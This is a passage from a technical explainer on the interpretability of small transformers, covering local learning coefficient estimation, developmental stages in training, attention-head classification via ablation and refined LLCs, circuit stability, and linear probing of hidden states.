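1. Start a chain at the checkpoint's weights, w*.
2. Draw a batch of texts and compute its loss and gradient at the chain's current weights.
3. Change the weights by −(ε/2)[nβ∇ℓ(w) + γ(w − w*)], and add random noise with variance ε to each weight.
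4. Record the batch loss, and repeat from step 2.
5. Run several independent chains, average the recorded losses, subtract the loss at w*, and multiply by nβ.

Hoogland and colleagues used these settings for their two-layer language model:

| Setting | Value | Role | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| nβ (inverse temperature) | 21.7 | Strength of the gradient relative to the noise | If the gradient term is too large, the estimate explodes |
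| γ (localisation) | 100 | Strength of the pull back to w* | If it is too weak, the chain escapes to weights with a lower loss |
| ε (step size) | 0.001 | Size of each move and of its noise | If it is too small, the estimate does not settle within the chain |
| Batch size | 100 texts | Precision of each gradient | Small batches make the gradient noisier |
| Chains and steps | 20 chains of 200 steps | Number of samples to average | Too few samples leave more random error |

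The LLC estimates use the same sequence of batches and noise at every checkpoint, which makes them easier to compare. Estimating the LLC at all checkpoints took about 200 GPU hours, compared with about 6 for training the model, though shorter runs with fewer chains need considerably fewer.

The original recipe sets β to 1/ln n, where n is the number of training examples. For five million training texts, it would give an nβ of about 324,000. Hoogland and colleagues used a much lower value, 21.7, which is what the recipe gives for n = 100, the size of one batch. They found that a higher temperature, meaning a lower nβ, can work better in practice.

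### From plateaus to stage boundaries

The model has the same two-layer, attention-only design as the one Wang and colleagues studied. Hoogland and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 10 steps and did most of their analysis on checkpoints 100 steps apart.

They marked a stage boundary wherever the LLC curve levelled off. To find these plateaus, they smoothed the curve and computed its slope against the logarithm of the training step, because the LLC changes more slowly later in training. They placed a boundary where the slope crossed zero, or where it came closest to zero and fell below a set threshold. The procedure is automatic once the settings are fixed, but the boundaries depend on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the logarithmic scale and the threshold.

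The idea comes from singular learning theory, a theory of Bayesian inference for models in which different weights can give the same predictions. Bayesian inference spreads probability over all possible weights. The region around a minimum gets more probability if it has a lower free energy, which is approximately

F = nℓ + λ ln n

If one solution has a loss of 2.00 and an LLC of 10, and another has a loss of 1.99 and an LLC of 20, the simpler one has the lower free energy until n reaches about 9,100 examples. After that, the more accurate one has the lower free energy, and the probability rapidly moves to it. A model that learned this way would go through a series of such jumps, with pauses between them.

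Gradient training follows a single path through the weights, so this is only an analogy. An earlier experiment on small autoencoders gave it some support, since both Bayesian inference and gradient training went through sudden transitions that were visible in the estimated LLC.

### The five stages

The plateaus divided the 50,000 training steps into five stages:

| Stage | Steps | Change in loss (nats) | Change in estimated LLC | Main development |
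|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Bigrams |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Multigrams and use of position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Convergence, with no specific change identified |

The last column comes from separate measurements, which Hoogland and colleagues used to check whether the boundaries meant anything.

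**LM1.** The check was a bigram score, the cross-entropy between the training data's bigram table and the model's predictions, averaged over 5,000 fixed positions. The score reached its minimum near the end of LM1, when the KL divergence between the table and the model was only about 0.3 nats. So by step 900 the model predicted much as a bigram model would. After that, the model's predictions moved away from the table.

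**LM2.** The model has a learned positional embedding, a vector for each position in the text. Replacing these vectors with zeros barely changed the loss until the end of LM1, but raised it after that. This fits the change from bigrams to longer patterns, because a model has to know the order of earlier tokens to use a trigram.

To test for longer patterns, the team took 1,000 common n-grams of each length and compared the model's loss on their last token with its loss at the same position in ordinary text. The ratio improved sharply during LM2 for n = 3 and n = 4, so the model was getting better at these sequences faster than at ordinary text. The team built the list by splitting entries from GPT-2's larger vocabulary into tokens from the model's own 5,000-token vocabulary, so many of the sequences spell single words or parts of words, such as "L", "in", "ux". The test also leaves out gapped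 multigrams like "keep … in mind".

**LM3.** In random token sequences, two first-layer heads attended increasingly to the preceding token. These are the previous-token heads of the induction circuit, and their scores kept rising through LM4. Their weights had already begun to align with those of the future induction heads during LM2, so that the second-layer heads could use the first-layer heads' output.

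During **LM4**, two second-layer heads began to attend to an earlier occurrence of the current token, again in random sequences. The loss at the 500th token also fell relative to the loss at the 50th, as expected if the model is making better use of the context. In a passage from a Harry Potter book, for example, the model became better at completing "Dursley" after the name's first appearance.

In LM5, the last stage, none of the measurements changed much, even though it took up two-thirds of the training steps. The loss still fell by 0.34 nats, almost twice as much as in LM3, so the model was clearly learning something. Hoogland and colleagues leave open what it learned, but they expect only large-scale changes to produce separate plateaus, so many small improvements could go unnoticed.

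### Repeated runs and other models

The first version of this work, *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024), based its language result on a single training run. The latest version adds runs with other random seeds, for a total of five. LM1 to LM4 appear in all five, including the small dip in LM3, which is therefore unlikely to be noise. LM5 splits into two stages in three of the runs, but the estimates that late in training are too noisy to show whether the split is real. The added runs mainly repeat the LLC curves, while the detailed checks of what each stage contains come from the main run.

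The pattern was less clear in a one-layer model. At step 900 it also reached its lowest bigram score and began to benefit from position and improve on common n-grams. But this was its second plateau, and its LLC had fallen between steps 400 and 900 for reasons the team did not investigate. A plateau can therefore occur without any known change in what the model does.

The team also trained a transformer with about 52,000 parameters on linear regression, where the model must infer a numerical rule from examples in its input. Its training also had five stages, all of which appeared in each of five runs. Standard curvature measures showed only one of the four boundaries between stages.

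In the regression model, the LLC fell by 12.3 and then 44.1 in two consecutive stages, while many of the weights that rescale its internal vectors went to zero. When such a weight is zero, some of the weights that follow it no longer affect the output, which lowers the LLC. The language model's LLC dip in LM3 has no comparable explanation, although it may involve interactions between heads. The free-energy argument doesn't fully account for these falls, since in its standard example the loss falls and the LLC rises.

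Features of the loss surface other than the LLC can also mark a transition. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* describes how a model learns to predict line breaks by counting characters. As this ability formed, the loss surface briefly had a direction of negative curvature, a sign that training was leaving a saddle point.

### Whether the estimates are true LLCs

The theory defines the LLC only at a local minimum, and a model partway through training is usually not at one. A chain that starts there might keep moving toward lower loss. Hoogland and colleagues report that their estimates are stable throughout training if the pull back to the checkpoint is strong enough. They also note that Lau and colleagues obtained correct values at weights reached by gradient training, which may not have been exact minima. They acknowledge that the estimator's apparent success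 far from a minimum is surprising and unexplained.

One explanation they suggest is that the estimate describes a different loss, for which the current weights are close to a minimum. A model at the end of LM1, for example, might be near a minimum for text that contained only bigram structure. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, SGLD chains stay close together when a truncated version of the data distribution replaces the original, which could support this explanation. One condition is that the replacement barely changes the gradient, and the proof does not show whether this holds for a real model during training.

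*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) criticizes the "ad-hoc localizing term" and the long sampling runs, and instead estimates the local volume from a small number of samples. The method can also measure distance by the KL divergence between the outputs of the original and altered networks. This divergence is zero at the current weights, so they are at a minimum at every stage of training.

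The strong pull towards the checkpoint also lowers the estimates. For a loss of w², the formula above gives nβ/(2nβ + γ), which is 0.15 when nβ = 21.7 and γ = 100, although the true LLC is 0.5. For w⁴, the estimate is about 0.006 instead of 0.25. The estimates also depend on how steep the loss is, while the true LLC does not. A loss of 0.01w² gives 0.002, which is less than the estimate for w⁴, although its true LLC is twice that of w⁴.

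The absolute numbers therefore mean little. The language model's estimate rose by about 58 over training, while a model with 3.36 million weights could have an LLC as high as 1.68 million. Some of that difference comes from real degeneracy and some from the settings, and nobody knows the true value for any transformer of this kind. The stage method uses only the ordering of the estimates, meaning whether they rise or fall between checkpoints. In one check, Hoogland and colleagues replaced their loss with one that better fits the theory's assumptions, and the ordering did not change. The simple examples above show that even the ordering can be wrong in principle, so the best reason to trust the stage boundaries is that they agree with the separate measurements.

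Deep linear networks, which only multiply matrices, provide a stricter test because their exact LLCs are known. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) reports that the estimator recovers the true values in such networks with up to 100 million parameters. It also notes that earlier evidence had left the estimator's accuracy unclear, particularly for large networks. These results don't guarantee that the estimator is accurate for transformers, which contain attention and other nonlinear operations. *Symmetries and Singularities* (2026) derives exact values for another model and suggests running the estimator on it.

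Adaptive step sizes can also improve the sampler. *From Global to Local* (2025) found that they made SGLD more accurate in a benchmark on linear networks. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses a version of SGLD with adaptive step sizes for transformers.

SGLD still needs tuning. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) reports that it was numerically stable only after a search for suitable settings. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) tried a range of settings, chose values at a bend in the resulting curve, and then plotted the loss along each chain to decide how many early steps to discard. It discarded 2,500 of 4,000 steps and used a γ of 0.01, 10,000 times smaller than the γ used for the language model. Estimates from different studies are therefore comparable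 only if their settings match.

### What the boundaries can explain

Even accurate boundaries would not show that changes in the loss surface cause the stages. Hoogland and colleagues call their evidence suggestive and leave the causal question to future work.

The architecture alone might also produce the stages. If each ability can develop only after the components it depends on, then improves quickly and levels off, training will look roughly staged. The LLC would then help date the changes but would not explain their order.

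The LLC depends on the data distribution as well as on the weights, so changing the data changes the LLC at each minimum, as *Patterning* (2026) points out. That paper uses susceptibilities, which measure how parts of a model respond to small shifts in the data. Wang and colleagues estimated the LLC for single heads and for particular kinds of text.

Hoogland and colleagues suspect that LM1's tokeniser makes the plateau at step 900 more pronounced. Its vocabulary has only 5,000 tokens, compared with GPT-2's 50,000, so each common bigram occurs much more often. Training the same model with the larger vocabulary would test this directly.

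## Finding which attention heads memorise and which run an algorithm

Stage boundaries show when a model changed but not which parts changed, so researchers work out what each attention head contributes to the predictions. Wang and colleagues did this for all sixteen heads of the two-layer model whose stages Hoogland and colleagues identified. They found that two heads complete repeated sequences, two more supply those heads with the previous token, and one mainly closes brackets. Most of the others store common multigrams.

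### A procedure for classifying heads

The usual notation gives the layer and then the head, both counted from zero, so 0:7 is the last head in the first layer and 1:5 is the sixth head in the second.

1. **Score the attention patterns.** Feed the model random tokens, then the same tokens again. A head's previous-token score is the average attention it gives to the position just before the current one. Its prefix-matching score is the average attention it gives to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. By these scores, the previous-token heads are 0:1 and 0:4, and the induction heads are 1:6 and 1:7.
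2. **Ablate each head.** Replace its output with its average over the dataset, so that the output no longer depends on the text, and record how much the loss rises at each token. Wang and colleagues did this on 100,000 training texts and kept the 1,000 most affected tokens for each head.
3. **Sort the affected tokens.** Test each one against the patterns in the table below, in that order, and stop at the first match.
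4. **Label the head** by the pattern that explains the largest share of its tokens, then read examples to check. A head with 30% Dyck patterns, 20% n-grams, 10% skip n-grams and 40% unexplained tokens counts as a Dyck head.
5. **Test for cooperation** between heads in different layers, using composition scores and path patching.

| Order | Pattern | Rule for a match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Induction | The token completes a sequence seen earlier in the text, and the head attends most to the position that the induction circuit would use |
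| 2 | Dyck | The token closes an earlier bracket, and any brackets in between nest correctly |
| 3 | Skip n-gram | The token completes an entry on a prepared list, such as "prevent … from" |
| 4 | n-gram | The run from the most-attended token to this one appears at least twice among the affected tokens |

A composition score measures how strongly a later head reads what an earlier head writes. The induction circuit relies on K-composition, in which the later head forms its keys from the earlier head's output. The score is

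‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖)

where W_OV combines the earlier head's value and output weights, W_QK combines the later head's query and key weights, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The vectors in this model have 256 entries, so two unrelated random matrices would score about 1/√256, or 0.06.

Composition scores depend only on the weights, whereas path patching tests whether the model uses the connection between two heads on actual text. To test the path from head A to head B, a researcher runs the model with A ablated and saves B's output. The researcher then runs the intact model on the same text, but replaces B's output with the saved one. Any change in the loss must come from A's effect on B, because A's other effects are unchanged.

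### What the sixteen heads do

| Head | Class | Tokens that ablation affects most |
|---|---|---|
| 0:1, 0:4 | Previous-token | Repeated sequences, especially proper nouns (0:1), and dates and runs of spaces (0:4) |
| 0:5 | Current-token | Several n-grams; its role is unclear |
| 0:0, 0:2, 0:3, 0:6 | Multigram | n-grams such as "plenty of room", and words after a closing parenthesis (0:2) or quotation mark (0:6) |
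| 0:7 | Multigram (Dyck) | Closing brackets, including nested ones |
| 1:0 | Multigram | Prices, "first-ever", "years ago" |
| 1:1, 1:2 | Multigram | Starts of sentences, proper nouns (1:1), dates (1:2) |
| 1:3 | Multigram (Dyck) | "neither … nor", "most … ever", the full stops in "N.A.S.A." |
| 1:4 | Multigram | "Associated Press", "keep … safe" |
| 1:5 | Multigram (Dyck) | Closing brackets, quotation marks and Markdown asterisks |
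| 1:6, 1:7 | Induction | Repeated sequences |

Head 1:5 has the clearest role. Dyck patterns account for 98% of the tokens it affects, and it attends mainly to the matching opening bracket. Other heads have mixed roles. For head 1:3, Dyck patterns account for 43% of affected tokens and skip n-grams for 33%. Wang and colleagues describe head 1:4 as the one remaining head mainly involved in skip n-grams (44%), but elsewhere they list it among the heads devoted almost entirely to n-grams.

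### The LLC of a single head

Sorting tokens shows what a head is for, but not how much it stores. To estimate that, Wang and colleagues refined the local learning coefficient (LLC) in two ways. The weight-refined LLC varies only the weights of one component and holds the rest of the model fixed. The data-refined LLC uses the loss on a chosen kind of text instead of the training distribution. A single measurement can combine both. If vol(c) is the volume of the component's weights for which the loss on the chosen text stays within c of its current value, then

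λ = −lim log₂ [vol(c/2) / vol(c)] as c approaches 0

This is the same exponent as before, since a volume proportional to c^λ shrinks by a factor of 2^λ when the tolerance c halves. The LLC, λ, is therefore the number of extra bits needed to specify the component's weights each time c halves. A head that stores many separate patterns should have a higher LLC than one that applies a single rule.

If a head has two weights, a and b, and the loss on ordinary text is a² + b², its weight-refined LLC is 1. If b only helps complete phrases that never occur in code, the loss on code is a², and its LLC refined to code is 1/2.

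The values for separate heads don't add up to the value for the whole model. If a and b belong to different heads and the loss is (a + b)², each head has a value of 1/2, and the two together also have a value of 1/2. So when heads share a function, its full value can be counted in each of them.

The estimator uses the same sampler as the full LLC, but updates only the chosen component's weights and draws its batches from the chosen text. Wang and colleagues used an nβ of 30, a γ of 200, and four chains of 200 steps. They computed a value for every head at checkpoints throughout training, producing one curve per head.

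### Similar curves, similar functions

The heads' curves start out alike and then diverge. To test whether they diverge by function, Wang and colleagues joined each head's curve on the training data to its curve on GitHub code and clustered the results with four algorithms.

In the second layer, all four clustering algorithms separated the two induction heads from the six multigram heads. With more clusters, the multigram heads split into pairs, one of which was the two Dyck heads, 1:3 and 1:5. The split between the other two pairs did not obviously match anything in the token analysis. In the first layer, the multigram head 0:0 was grouped with the previous-token and current-token heads when there were two clusters. With three, the algorithms disagreed about which head to separate next.

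The team chose the number of clusters by eye, because standard quality scores don't work well with only eight curves per layer. A random pick of two of the eight second-layer heads would include both induction heads one time in 28, so the match is better than chance but not overwhelming evidence on its own. Susceptibilities, a different measure based on small shifts in the data, later produced the same groups.

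Second-layer heads with low final weight-refined LLCs tend to do something that a short rule can describe, such as induction or bracket matching, while those with high values tend to store many multigrams. For each head, Wang and colleagues counted the distinct n-grams, skip n-grams and Dyck patterns among its affected tokens. This count explained 78% of the variance in the final values in the first layer and 81% in the second.

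This correlation depends partly on the counting method. Each pair of opening and closing tokens counts as one Dyck pattern, whatever text appears between them, while each different n-gram counts separately. A bracket head therefore gets a low count almost by definition. The count also covers only the 1,000 tokens that each head affects most, so it measures how varied those tokens are rather than the total number of patterns in the weights.

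A high refined LLC could also mean that a head matters more to the loss, whether or not it stores more, since the estimates rise with the steepness of the loss. Ranking the heads by how much the loss rose under one form of ablation gave nearly the same final order as ranking them by refined LLC, which is some evidence for this reading. The low values of the two induction heads are consistent with their running simple procedures, but stronger evidence is that they also work on random tokens.

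### Two induction heads that differ on code

At the end of training, heads 1:6 and 1:7 have almost identical weight-refined LLCs, and both match repeated sequences. These similarities leave open whether the two heads are interchangeable.

Code often repeats variable names and syntax but contains few of the phrases that multigram heads store. Wang and colleagues therefore predicted that measuring on code instead would raise the values of the induction heads and lower those of heads that specialise in multigrams uncommon in code. Both predictions held in the second layer. The switch also separated the two induction heads, giving 1:6 a clearly higher value than 1:7.

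This also led to the prediction that 1:6 specialises in the kinds of repetition common in code. The ablation examples are consistent with this, since the tokens that depend most on 1:6 involve punctuation and special characters more often than those that depend most on 1:7.

The curves on code also indicate that 1:7 formed several thousand steps before 1:6. To check this, the team ablated one head and measured how much the model still benefited from context, again by comparing its loss at the 500th and 50th tokens. When they ablated 1:7, the remaining improvement came at about the peak in 1:6's curve on code. It came at the peak in 1:7's curve when they ablated 1:6 instead, so giving a single date for "the formation of induction heads" would hide the gap between the two.

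Code seems unusual in this respect. The team also computed the whole model's LLC on children's stories, Wikipedia text, scientific abstracts, and French and Spanish text. The resulting curves looked like the original curve shifted up or down, while the curves for programming languages had a different shape.

Weights that minimise the loss on a mixture of texts may not minimise it on code alone, so the theory's assumption of a local minimum is even less secure here than for the ordinary LLC. The comparison also describes how the trained heads behave, so it cannot establish that code in the training data caused that behaviour. Wang and colleagues say only that code may have significantly influenced head 1:6, and testing that would require training the model again with less code.

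### The multigram circuit

A one-layer model can store skip-trigrams, but longer or nested patterns may need heads in both layers of a two-layer model. The two-layer model behaves much like a one-layer model until about LM3, the stage in which previous-token heads form. Wang and colleagues suspected that multigram heads would begin to work together around then, and that this might displace simpler patterns the heads had already learned.

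To look for this displacement, they needed a measure of how much each head stores about simple multigrams. They trained a one-layer transformer and used its predictions on real text as the target. The loss was the KL divergence between the one-layer model's predictions and the two-layer model's, and they computed each head's refined LLC on that loss.

Early in training, these values were close to the ordinary ones. They began to diverge around LM3, falling for the first-layer multigram heads and rising for the second-layer ones. By the end of training, the first-layer heads had lost much more relative to their ordinary values. The previous-token and induction heads showed the same drop, which was expected because they had taken on other functions. The drop was surprising for the first-layer multigram heads because ablating them still mainly affected multigrams.

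Some heads changed function during training. When the ablation was repeated at an earlier checkpoint, step 8,500, head 0:7 mattered most for completing words such as "Fitzgerald", "transient" and "transformation", which this tokeniser splits into several tokens. By the end of training, none of these were among the tokens most affected by ablating 0:7, which mainly hurt the prediction of closing brackets, as ablating 1:5 does. Head 0:0 predicted "ago" in phrases such as "years ago" at step 8,500. By the end, 1:0 did this, and 0:0 predicted "ago" only inside words such as "Santiago".

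Heads 0:7 and 1:5 could affect the same tokens independently, or one could use the other's output. Wang and colleagues used path patching to test the second possibility on artificial sentences with parentheses. They ablated the first-layer multigram heads, saved the resulting output of 1:5, and substituted it into an otherwise intact run. When the parentheses contained a quotation, this raised the loss on the closing marks, starting at about the time they had predicted. With simple parentheses, the substitution raised the loss during LM4 but had little effect by the end of training. So 1:5 apparently needs little input from those heads to close a simple parenthesis, but relies on them when the brackets are nested.

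The composition scores between the two groups of multigram heads fell during LM2. During LM4 they rose together, while the multigram heads' scores with the induction heads fell. Wang and colleagues call the resulting arrangement the multigram circuit, and they believe it is the first circuit for nested brackets found in a transformer trained on natural language.

The path patching is better evidence for this circuit than the composition scores. The scores for the first-layer multigram heads reach only about 0.08, compared with 0.06 for unrelated random matrices and roughly 0.15 for the previous-token heads. The only sign of cooperation in the scores is that they rise together.

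The circuit also does not prove that the model has a general rule for nesting. The nested test used one common combination, a quotation inside parentheses, and the model could have memorised how that combination ends. Testing deeper nesting and unfamiliar combinations of brackets would distinguish a general rule from memorisation.

### How attribution goes wrong

A head's function can change during training, so a label from the final checkpoint may not apply earlier. Both previous-token heads started out as n-gram heads. At step 8,500, head 0:0 spread its attention over all the single spaces in the preceding text, but it had largely stopped doing so by the end of training. A graph that colours each head's curve by its final class can therefore make it look as if the head had that function all along. Repeating the classification at several checkpoints avoids this problem.

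Ablation also mixes direct and indirect effects. Removing a previous-token head hurts the prediction of repeated sequences, but only because an induction head depends on its output. A researcher can't separate the two effects from the loss alone, and so might count head 0:7 as a second bracket-closing head. Path patching can separate them, but only for one path at a time, so the researcher must already have a path in mind.

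The results also depend on what replaces the head's output, which can be its average output, zeros, or its output on a different text. Wang and colleagues compared all three methods and found mostly similar curves, but only zeros produced a peak for 1:3 between LM2 and LM3. Using the output from a different text separated the types of head most clearly. Ablation still distinguished 1:6 from the multigram heads less clearly than the refined LLC did, but it showed more clearly that 0:0 was unusual early in training.

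The multigram heads are those left after removing the previous-token, current-token and induction heads, and they have little else in common. The last rule in the sorting procedure is easy to pass, because a sequence needs to appear only twice and can have any length. If a head attends mostly to the current token, its "n-gram" is the current token and the next one, and common pairs of tokens will repeat by chance.

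The skip n-gram rule relies on a list of phrasal verbs that the team compiled by reading affected tokens, so it can miss verbs they didn't notice. For head 0:7, automatic sorting classified only 23% of the tokens as Dyck patterns. When the team read the rest, they found that some were quotation marks the program had misclassified, and others were capitalised text between runs of spaces, which resembles a bracketed phrase. The label "Dyck head" therefore depends heavily on human judgement.

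The sorting also uses only extreme cases. With 1,024 tokens in each text, the 1,000 most affected tokens are about one in every 100,000. A head is hardest to replace on these tokens, and it may do something different on typical ones. Sorting a random sample of tokens, weighted by the rise in loss, would be a useful check.

### How much circuits vary with data and settings

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much such findings depend on the researcher's data and choices. They studied automated methods that search for a circuit, the small set of connections responsible for a behaviour. These methods score each connection by how much the output changes when the connection's value is replaced with its value from an altered input. They average the scores over many inputs and keep the highest-scoring connections.

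The tests used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters. The tasks were to complete a sentence with the right name, make a verb agree with its noun, and name a year later than a given one.

Even exact scores varied widely across inputs. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's score was often about half its mean. With edge attribution patching, a faster method that estimates the scores from gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

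To see how this affects whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues searched for circuits repeatedly on varied data. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 25 connections each that share 18 have an index of 0.56. They also measured circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

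| What varied | Mean Jaccard index | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs resampled with replacement | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New inputs of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Resampling with replacement leaves out about 37% of the inputs and repeats others, which may partly explain why it caused the most variation. The last row isn't fully comparable with the other two because the team did not paraphrase the verb task, where circuit errors were high. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean index is at least 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets. The average in the first row is well below that.

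Changing the method's settings had a larger effect. For the instruction-tuned Llama model, the circuits from seven configurations were compared with the most central of those circuits. In the year task, the index was as low as 0.086, or three shared connections between circuits with 10 and 28 connections. In the name task, it was as low as 0.071, or one shared connection between circuits with nine and six.

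Some of the circuits behind these numbers were poor. In the name task, every configuration produced a circuit that disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of inputs, so these circuits may be different failures to find the mechanism. Méloux and colleagues also note that instability alone doesn't prove that several circuits explain the behaviour equally well, since some of the instability may come from limited data or the approximate scores.

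The figures don't transfer directly to the two-layer model, where the units are sixteen whole heads and the classification uses exact ablation. But they are a reason to run a simple check on that model by resampling the texts, repeating the sorting, and reporting how often each head gets the same label. The check would matter most for mixed heads such as 1:3 and 1:4. The label of 1:5, which has 98% of its tokens in one class, probably wouldn't change.

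### Other training runs

The classification above comes from the first of four training runs by Wang and colleagues. Each run produced one current-token head. Two runs had two induction heads and two previous-token heads, and the other two had one of each. The remaining heads appeared to be multigram heads.

The positions of these heads varied between runs. The current-token head was 0:5 in the first run, 0:6 in two others and 0:2 in the fourth. Researchers therefore have to match heads across runs by what they do rather than by number.

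Clusters fitted to the first run mostly sorted the heads of the other runs correctly, but in one run a previous-token head was assigned to the current-token cluster, and in another the current-token head did not stand out. These results are stronger evidence for the link between curves and functions than the original clustering, because the team did not use the new runs to choose the number of clusters.

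In some runs, the whole model's LLC did not fall during LM3, although Hoogland and colleagues report that dip in all five of their runs. The two teams used different sampler settings, which might explain the disagreement. The decline in the multigram heads' LLC values was more consistent, beginning after LM2 in every run. The comparison between runs covers only the curves and the types of head, and the path patching behind the multigram circuit comes from the first run alone.

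## Reading hidden states with trained probes

Ablation shows which heads a prediction depends on, but not what information the model's hidden states contain. A hidden state is the vector in the residual stream at one layer and position. It might encode the current word's part of speech or its place in a sentence's structure. Researchers can test for such a property by training a probe to predict it from the hidden state. If the training text comes from a known source, such as a grammar they wrote, they can compute the property exactly and check whether the hidden states reflect it.

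### How to train and score a probe

1. Run the model on text with known labels, and record the hidden state h at each position in one layer.
2. Keep the model's weights fixed and fit a linear map from h to the label. For categories, the probe's prediction is softmax(Ah + b), and training minimises the cross-entropy. For quantities, least squares fits y ≈ Wh + c.
3. Score the probe on text that it was not fitted to, by its accuracy or its mean squared error.
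4. Repeat this at every checkpoint with a newly fitted probe, because a property can move to a different direction in the hidden states as the model trains. The scores plotted against training steps then date the property.

Probes are usually linear because a more flexible probe could compute the property itself instead of reading it from the hidden state. Even a linear probe can score well for the wrong reasons, so researchers use three kinds of control.

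An untrained model's random weights scramble the input without erasing it, so a probe can often recover the current word and use it to guess the property being tested. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this effect in ELMo, a recurrent language model, by comparing its trained layers with untrained ones that received the same trained word vectors.

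**Random labels.** Hewitt and Liang also introduced control tasks, which measure how much a probe can memorise. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each distinct word one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random tags.

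| Layer (linear probe) | Real tags, % | Random tags, % | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| First trained layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Second trained layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The probe on the second layer is hardly more accurate on real tags than the probe on the untrained layer, but it is much less accurate on random tags. It therefore probably relies less on word identity and more on something the model learned. On the first layer, a small neural network used as a probe reached 97.3% on real tags, almost the same as the linear probe, but it also reached 92.8% on random tags, so its high score is weaker evidence of what the model learned.

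*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* objects that control tasks are unlike language, because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb but always gets the same random tag in a control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. Its own method scored 74.5% on them, which made it look like the least selective probe, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to describe the labels given the hidden states, and reports that this avoids the tuning that selective probes require.

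**An intervention** tests whether the model uses the property, which the first two controls cannot show. A researcher edits the hidden state to encode a different value, runs the remaining layers, and checks whether the output changes accordingly. For example, if a probe reads "plural" from a subject noun, changing the state to "singular" should make the model favour "is" over "are". An edit of the same size in a random direction is a useful comparison.

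### Reading a grammar from the hidden states

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained 86-million-parameter models, built like GPT-2 small, on strings from context-free grammars. Their hardest grammar has seven levels, from the root at level 1 to the tokens at level 7. Every level below the root has three symbols, and each rule replaces a symbol with two or three symbols from the next level. A typical string has about 250 tokens. Many short stretches fit several rules, so parsing a string usually requires dynamic programming, which solves short spans first and combines them into longer ones.

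The models saw only the strings. The probe had to name the symbol above each token at every level, which often depends on later tokens, so it read the hidden states of the whole string:

G_i = Σ_r Σ_k w_r(i, k) f_r(h_k)

Each f_r is a linear map, and the weights w_r depend only on the positions i and k, so the prediction is still linear in the hidden states. The table gives its accuracy as a percentage.

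| Level | Untrained | Step 2,500 | Step 25,000 | Step 50,000 | Fully trained | Halfway point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (just above the tokens) | 71.3 | 99.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | Before step 2,500 |
| 5 | 49.9 | 84.2 | 97.2 | 97.5 | 97.6 | Before step 2,500 |
| 4 | 44.6 | 57.2 | 90.6 | 93.3 | 94.3 | Steps 2,500–5,000 |
| 3 | 59.1 | 59.9 | 76.3 | 84.4 | 88.4 | Steps 20,000–22,500 |
| 2 (just below the root) | 68.6 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 80.5 | 85.9 | About step 35,000 |

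Allen-Zhu and Li do not name the grammar behind their checkpoint results, but the values at late checkpoints closely match those for the hardest grammar, so the table's untrained and fully trained columns use results from that grammar. The untrained model is a variant that encodes position differently. The last column marks the point where accuracy is halfway between the untrained and final values.

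The untrained column shows that an untrained model does just as well as the model at 2,500 steps on level 2, so the latter's 68.7% accuracy is not evidence of early knowledge of the grammar. The step at which a level counts as learned depends on the chosen accuracy threshold. With a threshold of 80%, that step moves from about step 35,000 to step 47,500 for level 2.

The levels nearest the tokens reach the threshold first, whichever threshold is used. This order resembles the progression from short n-grams to longer ones, but the grammar alone doesn't explain it. A model that parses from the bottom up needs the lower symbols before it can work out the higher ones, so the order could also come from this dependency in the computation.

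Allen-Zhu and Li also give evidence against simple memorisation. They estimate from the lack of repeats among 20,000 generated strings that the models can produce at least 400 million different symbol sequences at an intermediate level of the hardest grammar, which is more than the models have parameters. They also argue that the models largely imitate dynamic programming. At the end of a subtree (the stretch of tokens that comes from one symbol), the hidden states at that position and its neighbours were enough to identify the symbol. After they corrected for distance, attention also favoured the ends of nearby subtrees, where a dynamic program would need to read.

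One of Allen-Zhu and Li's comparisons weakens the link between the probe results and this algorithm. They trained a variant whose heads always average over fixed windows of earlier tokens, whatever the text. On the hardest grammar, the probe read level 2 from this variant with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 85.9% for the ordinary model, and the variant's next-token probabilities were also closer to the grammar's. So the hidden states can encode the grammar without the attention pattern they observed. The ordinary model may still use that pattern, but the probe results can't establish that it does.

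*Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) notes that this line of work also does not explain how training produces such algorithms or how much data this takes. The checkpoint results show when the information becomes readable to a probe, but they leave both questions open.

### Belief states predicted from the data source

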